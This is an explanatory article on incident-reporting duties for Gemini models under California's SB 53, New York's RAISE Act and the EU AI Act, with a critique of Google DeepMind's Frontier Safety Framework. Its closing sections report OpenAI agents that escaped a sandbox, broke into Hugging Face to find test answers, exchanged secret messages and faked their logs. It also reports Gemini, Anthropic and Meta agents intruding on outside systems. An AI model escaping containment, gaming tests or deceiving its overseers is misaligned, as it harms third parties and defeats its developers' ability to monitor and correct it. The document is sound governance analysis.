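# Reporting safety incidents with Gemini models: Google DeepMind's framework and the duties in California, New York and the EU

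## What an incident report is and which rules bind Google

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models offered to the public and to businesses. When something goes wrong with a Gemini model, the jurisdiction and the kind of harm determine whom Google must tell and how soon. In California, Google has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York, from 1 January 2027, it will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). In the European Union, Google must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the deadline varies with the harm. Many failures meet none of these definitions, and these laws do not require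 Google to report them.

Such duties are new. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, dates from September 2025. Before that, voluntary commitments largely governed the most advanced AI, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

### Reporting, sharing and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines an incident report as a formal notice to a designated public authority that a qualifying event has happened. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The report goes one way, from the company to the authority, and the company usually sends it because a law requires it. People often use "incident reporting" more loosely, for anything a company does or discloses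 after a failure, but the brief distinguishes it from information sharing and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly about dangers that have not yet caused harm, and it depends on trust. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead that work, with help from outside forensic consultants or government agencies in serious cases.

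Suppose that a Gemini agent, told to attack a mock network, gets into a real company's servers (something close to this happened in May 2026). Engineers who cut the agent's connection and help the company fix the vulnerability are responding to the incident. If Google DeepMind then describes the failure to OpenAI and Anthropic so that they can check their own test set-ups, it is sharing information. Only a notice to an authority such as Cal OES is a report. Google could do any one of these without the others, so it might contain an intrusion within the hour and still break the law by not reporting it.

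In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security work. The Forum would like near-misses and other minor events to go through voluntary channels like this one rather than mandatory reporting. It argues that a very broad duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal obligation. The argument has some merit, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The Forum has so far piloted its channel only among member companies and is still exploring how to include governments, so a near-miss shared only through that channel currently reaches Google's competitors but no public authority.

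### The five parts of a reporting procedure

Any reporting procedure needs a definition of what must be reported, someone who decides whether an event meets it, a deadline, a recipient and a list of what the report must contain. Laws that look similar can differ greatly in one of these parts.

The trigger is the kind of event that creates a duty to report. Lawmakers can define it by harm that has occurred, such as a death, or by something the model did, such as deceiving its developer. A harm-based definition is easier to apply but leaves out near-misses. The Forum favours concrete thresholds or categories of harm, because companies will interpret vague wording differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports.

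The developer initially decides whether an event qualifies as an incident, since it holds the logs and will usually learn of the event first. California also accepts reports from members of the public, but they will rarely have the evidence to show that an event qualifies.

A deadline's starting point (the deadline trigger) can matter as much as its length. For example, a model might enter a stranger's server on 1 March. A monitoring tool flags odd traffic on 3 March, an engineer works out what happened on 10 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 March that the event meets the legal definition. A 15-day period would end on 16 March, 18 March, 25 March or 4 April, depending on which event starts it. A shorter deadline is not always better, and the Forum warns that a deadline that presupposes a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports.

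What can happen after a report depends on which authority receives it. Cal OES coordinates California's response to emergencies, New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. An authority that can receive reports may lack the staff or expertise to act on them, as the Forum also points out.

California and New York require developers to report the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use, meaning use of the model by the developer's own staff or systems, including before release. The California list is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, and the New York list is in a summary of the law by the insurance publisher IRMI. A company can complete a report this short before it understands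 the cause, but the brevity also limits how much others can learn from it.

### Why governments want reports and companies hesitate

California's legislators gave their reasons for requiring incident reports in SB 53 itself. One is that prompt reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and allow them to act, which fits the choice of an emergency office, Cal OES, to receive them. Another is to provide evidence for policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened an expert group, which recommended incident reporting among its near-term priorities. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names.

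Reports can also help companies learn from each other's mistakes. A developer sees little of its competitors' failures, so an authority that receives reports from all developers is better placed to notice when several have made the same mistake. Aviation and nuclear energy, which the Forum cites as models, have worked on sharing such lessons for much longer.

Without a report, officials may have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

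Companies still have reasons to hold back. A precise account of how a model got past a safeguard is useful to the next attacker, and a collection of such accounts on a government server is worth stealing. A report is also a dated admission that a regulator or plaintiff may later use against the company. When Google agreed in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, it warned about demands to disclose trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The warning concerned the EU rules in general, but a report on a model's failure could easily involve trade secrets too.

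SB 53 partly addresses these worries. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. The act's section on reporting grants no immunity from lawsuits, so the worry about liability remains.

### Why the rules cover Google

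The two state laws apply to a "frontier developer". SB 53 defines this as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Size matters less for incident reports than for other duties because both states require every frontier developer to report, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* confirms for New York.

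Google is large enough to be covered, since its parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The evidence on compute is less direct because Google does not publish the figure for its Gemini models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Gemini 3 Pro came out nine months after Grok-3 and very likely exceeds the threshold too. Commentators assume that the law covers Google. Wharton's *SB 53* gives Google as an example of a covered company, and Brookings names Google DeepMind as one of some five to eight. Brookings also states that no current model comes near the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimates contradict this.

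Both state laws build on the idea of "catastrophic risk", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that they define it identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of the following:

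- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the casualty figure and conduct of these kinds, while Wharton's summary presents them as alternatives. Requiring both makes the category much narrower. A model that breaks into a company on its own and copies a few files has carried out a cyberattack, but it has caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

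The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and adds others, in Article 55, for models with "systemic risk". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so any model that brings Google under those laws also exceeds the EU threshold. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names an Irish subsidiary, Google Ireland Limited, as the legal provider of the Gemini 3 Pro family, which has been on the EU market since November 2025 and includes later models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

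Google has also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory, and MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would sign in full. The full Code includes the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act's duty to report would bind Google even without the Code, but by signing, Google chose to show that it complies by following the Code's procedure.

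### When the duties began

The EU's duties took effect first, on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. The Commission says that during that year the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require information, access to a model and measures to reduce risk, to have a model withdrawn from the market, and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's postponement of its separate rules on "high-risk" AI systems does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much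 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has since passed its own law that includes incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. A federal executive order has cast some doubt on state AI laws but does not itself override them (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*).

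When the Gemini break-ins happened in May 2026, California's reporting duty was in force but New York's was not. The EU's duties also applied, though the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for breaching them.

### Google DeepMind's own framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, before any of these duties applied. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. It centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the CCL for cyber risk, for example, if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to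 add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Other CCLs cover weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research. Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first general release, and if it has reached one, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. Because a CCL describes what a model could do rather than something that has happened, reaching one is not itself an incident, and a model below every CCL can still cause one. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but found its new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on the company's internal judgement. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and describe in it how the company identifies and responds to critical safety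 incidents.

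## What Google DeepMind's framework says about incidents

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework contains no procedure for reporting an incident to anyone outside Google. The 20-page document mentions incidents in four places, three about what the company can learn from them and one about the security of a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Another clause covers disclosure to governments, but whether it applies depends on a model's capabilities, and it can apply when nothing has gone wrong.

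### Learning from incidents

The framework's fullest passage on incidents is in the part on risk assessment. Google DeepMind writes there that it strives to learn from "post-market monitoring", its observation of models already in use, including through its "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" in the framework's risk domains. These are the domains the CCLs cover, with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) now grouped with AI research. The company uses what it learns to improve its tools, training, policies and response efforts. The framework mentions reporting incidents only here, and "and/or" leaves open whether the company will report any particular incident. "Reporting" could equally mean reports within Google or to an authority.

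Version 3.1 added a glossary of more than 20 terms, but it doesn't include "incident". It does include "response plan", which in the framework means the plan that Google DeepMind draws up when test results suggest that a model may soon reach a CCL, rather than a plan for emergencies.

When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. After release, it may revise the safety case and the safeguards based on monitoring, including information about incidents. Any material change to the safety case goes to "the appropriate governance function" for review. The same steps apply to models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, and for these models they also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as building the company's security infrastructure. Past incidents can also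 matter before release, because Google DeepMind needs stronger safeguards to accept the remaining risk if people have often tried to misuse models of similar ability.

All this applies only to a model that has reached a CCL or, in two of the domains, a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold that version 3.1 introduced for significant but not severe harm. Cyber risk has no TCL. If criminals used a released Gemini model to break into a hospital's network, the break-in could lead Google DeepMind to revise the safety case and tighten the safeguards, but only if the model had reached the cyber CCL. Otherwise, only the general undertaking to learn from monitoring would apply. The break-in might suggest that the original tests had underestimated the model, but the framework's stated reason for a new capability assessment is a more capable version of the model. The framework fits incidents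 during pre-release testing even less well, since "post-market" monitoring starts once a model is in use.

A serious incident might prompt a review of the framework. Google DeepMind reviews it at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. The evidence it lists for such a review includes research, test results and information from industry forums. Incidents are not listed, though the company could presumably consider them.

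The remaining mention is of "24/7 incident response capabilities", one example of the measures that may make up Security Level 2+. Google DeepMind recommends this standard for models at the misuse CCLs. It is meant to stop outsiders or disloyal staff from stealing or altering the weights. These responders would deal with an intruder in Google's systems, but the framework does not assign them to deal with a Gemini model that has intruded into someone else's.

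### Who decides

In the framework's one-paragraph section on governance, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive, with clear responsibilities at every level and "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". Timely reporting depends on escalation, because an engineer who notices strange traffic has to know whom to tell, and the information has to reach someone with the authority to decide that the event is reportable. The section does not identify that person or the steps in between.

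*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside review mentioned earlier, is by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It asks who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. Leaving these questions unanswered matters more after an incident than before a launch, because Google can postpone a launch until its teams agree, but incident reports have statutory deadlines.

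Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, gives more detail on the bodies involved and on how Google detects misuse. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. The report describes no role for either body after an incident. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse in Google's consumer products, using logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners. This monitoring might well catch a fraudster using the Gemini app, but it is less clear that it would catch a model misbehaving in an internal test.

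### Disclosure to governments

Under the framework, if a model is at a CCL and Google DeepMind itself judges that the model presents an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, the company aims to "share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help to make frontier AI safer.

Google itself judges whether every condition is met: whether a model has reached a CCL, whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk, and whether telling a government would help. Even when all the conditions hold, "aim to" expresses only an intention, so Google could tell nobody and still claim to have followed the framework. The framework sets no deadline, and it lets Google choose the "appropriate" authorities, which could be Cal OES, the EU's AI Office, a national security agency or some other body.

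An incident could trigger the clause indirectly. If attackers found a way around the safeguards on a model at the cyber CCL, Google might conclude that the risk was no longer under control and inform a government. But if its engineers quickly fixed the weakness, the risk would arguably no longer be "unmitigated", and the clause would not apply, even if the attackers had already done serious damage. An incident involving a model below every CCL cannot trigger the clause.

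Version 3.1 also narrowed the disclosure clause in one respect, perhaps unintentionally. Version 3.0 had an exploratory CCL for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google DeepMind could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Version 3.1 keeps almost the same definition but makes it a TCL, and the disclosure clause covers only CCLs. On a literal reading, Google DeepMind no longer says it intends to tell a government if it finds that a model could evade oversight, unless the model has also reached a CCL. The change did tighten the company's internal requirements, because a model that reaches the new level must undergo periodic risk assessments, whereas the old level was purely illustrative.

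Under the framework, Google might share information about the model, including its relevant characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk, all subject to confidentiality. The framework does not list the date of an incident, the people harmed or the sequence of events. Google DeepMind says it may also consider telling other outside organisations so that they can learn from its experience. This would be voluntary information sharing of the kind the Frontier Model Forum promotes.

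Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar but firmer commitment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, quotes Anthropic's voluntary safety policy as it stood in November 2025. In it, Anthropic wrote "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs protections above the company's second safety level. Like Google DeepMind's commitment, this one is triggered by a finding about a model's capabilities. But Anthropic wrote "will" where Google DeepMind wrote "aim to", and it at least specified which country's government it would notify.

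### How the text has changed since 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) does not contain the disclosure clause. It says only that the company was exploring internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies", for example when a model met the thresholds in its evaluations. If Google had adopted such a policy, outsiders might have heard earlier than they would under the present clause, because those thresholds were meant to give warning before a model reached a CCL. Version 1.0 also described a level of safeguards designed to keep the number of incidents below a figure fixed in advance, a target that Version 3.1 does not include.

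The clause first appeared, in nearly its present form, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). That version was also the most open about who makes decisions. When a model reached an alert threshold, a corporate body such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. None of these bodies had an explicit duty to handle incidents, but outsiders knew which ones to ask about. Version 2.0 also called for periodic reviews of safeguards, which would draw on incidents of misuse, including failed attempts, and on statistics about escalation.

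Version 3.0, published in September 2025, kept the disclosure clause with minor wording changes. It dropped the governance section and replaced the councils' names with "the appropriate governance function". Its instructions for after release mentioned monitoring but not incidents.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind put incidents back into those instructions, added the sentence about detecting and reporting them, and wrote the new paragraph on governance. It did not restore the names of the councils, and it left the wording of the disclosure clause essentially unchanged. The framework is therefore more explicit than before about learning from incidents, but less explicit about who is in charge. Version 3.1 was the first version published after SB 53 took effect, and Google DeepMind evidently had the law in mind, since a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement of its framework for complying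 with it.

### What California requires the framework to describe

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it "approaches" a list of subjects. The list includes "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (section 22757.12(a)(8), as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, 2025). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This requirement is separate from the duty to report incidents to Cal OES, so a company could report every incident on time and still publish a framework that doesn't comply.

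Google's best argument that version 3.1 complies is that the provision sets no minimum level of detail. The framework mentions detecting, mitigating, responding to and reporting incidents, and it explains how incident information can lead to changes in safeguards. But it never uses the term "critical safety incident", and it does not explain how Google would recognise one or what its staff would then do. The law requires a company to describe how it approaches these tasks, and listing them barely does that, though a regulator might accept it.

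The wording also affects what California can enforce. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check on them. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A whistleblower at Google would find it hard to show that the company had broken its commitments on incidents, because those passages are worded with "strive", "may" and "aim to".

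### What other developers have published

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks on reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Google DeepMind, as it did for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The most concrete account came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, in its answers to the institute's survey. Z.ai reported a formal emergency plan with an activation threshold, a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and agreed contacts in government agencies. It also said it could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

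Anthropic and OpenAI have since published separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic's came first, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says in its announcement that the framework covers the response to safety incidents, as well as risk assessment and the protection of model weights. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

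OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, describes how the company handles incidents from discovery to report. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. An internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan governs how staff decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, sends information to the authorities "within the required deadlines".

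OpenAI's internal response plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does, in terms suited to operational decisions, so staff can start to contain a problem before lawyers have classified it. This would be useful at any developer. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible under SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible under the EU's Code of Practice. The published text does not give the deadlines or name the person who decides that an incident is reportable, and the response plan itself is not public.

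The most detailed published procedure is in METR's example framework, which is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR wrote it mainly to show what a text based on the EU's Code might look like, and added material from SB 53 in November 2025. The text is in the public domain, so any company may copy it. METR does not present it as an ideal, and states that it does not believe the example is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

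In the example, the developer looks for incidents through its own monitoring and in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The deadline for its first report ranges from 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to 15 days. This runs from when the developer learns that its model caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The head of research or product, or a manager they designate, runs the response, which may include disabling accounts, restricting access to the model or halting its training.

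The table compares the three texts on the five parts of a reporting procedure. Its entries for Google DeepMind are based on the disclosure clause, which is the closest thing in the framework to a duty to report.

| Part | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model at a CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk | An incident meets the criteria of an applicable law | A model has caused, or probably caused, a serious incident |
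| Who decides | Not named | Responsible companies named, but no individual or team | A senior manager runs the response; nobody is named to decide on reporting |
| Deadline | None | "Required deadlines", without figures | 24 hours to 15 days for the first report |
| Recipient | "Appropriate government authorities" | "Appropriate authorities" | Relevant authorities, including the AI Office and Cal OES |
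| Contents | Possibly model characteristics, test results and mitigation plans | Relevant information from the investigation and remediation | Nine items, including dates, harm, chain of events and root cause |

Version 3.1 has none of the five parts of a procedure for reporting incidents. Its trigger and list of contents are reasonably clear, but they apply to warnings about dangerous capabilities rather than reports of incidents. Such warnings are valuable because they can reach a government before anyone is hurt, but they do not replace reports of harm that has already happened.

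### Procedures that Google has not published

Google very probably has more detailed procedures than the framework describes. Google DeepMind refers to its incident response and escalation as already in place, and few companies have more experience of running large computer systems under attack. Google also has good reason to keep some details private, because a full response plan would help an attacker learn which alarms to avoid. OpenAI also keeps its plan private.

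Google may also have given the AI Office a fuller text than it has published. It has signed the EU's Code, and METR's example, which follows the Code closely, has the developer give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of completing it. OpenAI, for its part, describes its published document as the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code.

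Google's other public documents add little about incident response. The report published with Gemini 3 describes how Google tested the model against the CCLs and why it judged the model safe to release, so it covers the period before any incident in public use. The GovAI reviewer noted that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not appear to have published a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomed this, having argued before that the separation was unnecessary. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework alone, which is simpler, that document has to cover incident response, as both of the other companies' compliance frameworks do.

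Outsiders cannot tell from version 3.1 whether Google is prepared for an incident. This is a fair criticism because SB 53 requires a public description for that purpose. ZwillGen notes that companies may redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But Google could name the team that decides whether an incident is reportable, and the authorities it would notify, without helping an attacker.

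Google's legal duty to report comes from the statutes, so the words "aim to" in its own framework do not weaken it. Google must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES on time, even though version 3.1 mentions neither the office nor the deadline.

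## California: reports to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53

Google has to report an event to Cal OES only if it fits one of four descriptions in SB 53, and three of the four require that someone or something has already come to harm. Under the definition in AGORA's copy of the act, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
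- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control to Cal OES if the incident causes even one minor injury, because the wording is "bodily injury" rather than "serious injury". If nobody is hurt, neither ground requires a report, even if a thief copies a model's entire weights or a model runs for weeks on a stranger's servers.

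The threshold for harm from a catastrophic risk is much higher. On the natural reading, the harm must reach the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The phrase could also cover smaller harm from a danger that might have killed more than 50 people, but a company judging its own case is unlikely to read it that way. Property includes intangible property, so lost data could count towards the $1 billion. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

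Deception is the only ground for reporting that doesn't require harm, so a near-miss can be reportable only if it involves deception. The model must deceive its own developer, and lying to a user or another company doesn't count. Companies also don't have to report deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because the act doesn't define how large an increase in catastrophic risk is "material".

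### From discovery to report

Under the enacted text, a developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", although a legislative analysis for the California Assembly describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself. A company that learns of an incident late still has the full 15 days to report it, and the period never starts if the company's monitoring misses the incident altogether.

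It is less clear whether a company "discovers" an incident when it learns of the event or when it concludes that the event meets the definition. The act's separate 24-hour rule starts when a developer "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk, so it depends on the developer knowing a particular fact about the incident. The 15-day rule has no such wording, which favours counting from when the company learns of the event. On that reading, the 15 days keep running while the company's lawyers review whether the event meets the definition.

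If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. The act does not clearly say that this notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would send both.

The 24-hour rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped model starts to interfere with a hospital's ventilators but no patient has yet come to harm. The loss of control isn't reportable yet, even though patients are in danger. The rule would apply only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires. Without that deception, SB 53 would not require the company to call the hospital, though any sensible company would.

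Developers file reports through an online portal. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre links to the portal from a page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which refers readers to the bill for more information. In May 2026 the page gave no guidance on judging whether an event meets the definition. A report needs only the same four items as in New York, including the date and a short description. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so Cal OES may never learn an incident's cause.

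The duty covers only frontier models. Developers are also encouraged to report incidents with models below the compute threshold, which might include some of the smaller Gemini models.

Under the section on reporting, which Counsel Stack reproduces as codified, Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, even if they don't require a report to California. Failing to meet them would still violate the state law. This option has had little practical use so far because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

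### What happens to the information

Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Members of the public use the same portal as developers and must also explain why the event qualifies. Employees can instead raise safety concerns under SB 53's whistleblower protections (Fortune, 2025).

Cal OES or the attorney general may share the confidential reports within state and federal government, but the act does not mention sharing them with other AI developers, foreign regulators or a company that a model attacked. The section also does not require Cal OES to warn anyone, so a report might lead to no action outside the office.

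Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The state could learn from the summaries about dangers in models that the public has never used, well before an injury occurs. But because they cover risk assessments rather than events, a company could describe its containment measures in general terms without mentioning that a model got past them last month, as long as the summary was not materially misleading.

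The annual summary that Cal OES must send the legislature from 2027 may not reveal much. The law covers only a handful of companies, so the office may have to omit many details to keep them anonymous. If no company reported anything in 2026, the first summary will have no company reports to aggregate, and legislators will not be able to tell whether the companies had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them.

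In a separate annual review, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department need not review the definition of "critical safety incident", so it need not consider whether the reporting threshold is too high.

A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's, according to Fortune. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $3 billion for every $100 billion in revenue. Bad publicity from concealing an incident would probably hurt a company of Google's size more than California's fine. SB 53 excuses false statements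 about risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but its reporting section has no such exception for a company that honestly misjudges whether it must report an event.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in

The law had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.

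The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI later said the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

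In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which the San Francisco news site Mission Local summarised. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

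OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right on three of the four grounds, because nobody had reported an injury or a theft of OpenAI's weights, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

Whether the deception provision applies is a closer question. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Agents that falsify their logs during a hacking test therefore arguably fall outside the exclusion, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the answer would depend on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".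 OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. A critic could reply that agents able to coordinate in secret, conceal their actions and break into another company have most of the skills they would need to cause far greater harm.

Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, and Mission Local's account of the hearing doesn't explain how Cal OES assessed the deception ground. The office's conclusion is defensible, but the statute doesn't compel it, and another developer in the same position could reasonably decide to report.

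Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their models, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The Gemini break-ins of May 2026 also raise the question of whether SB 53 covers them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

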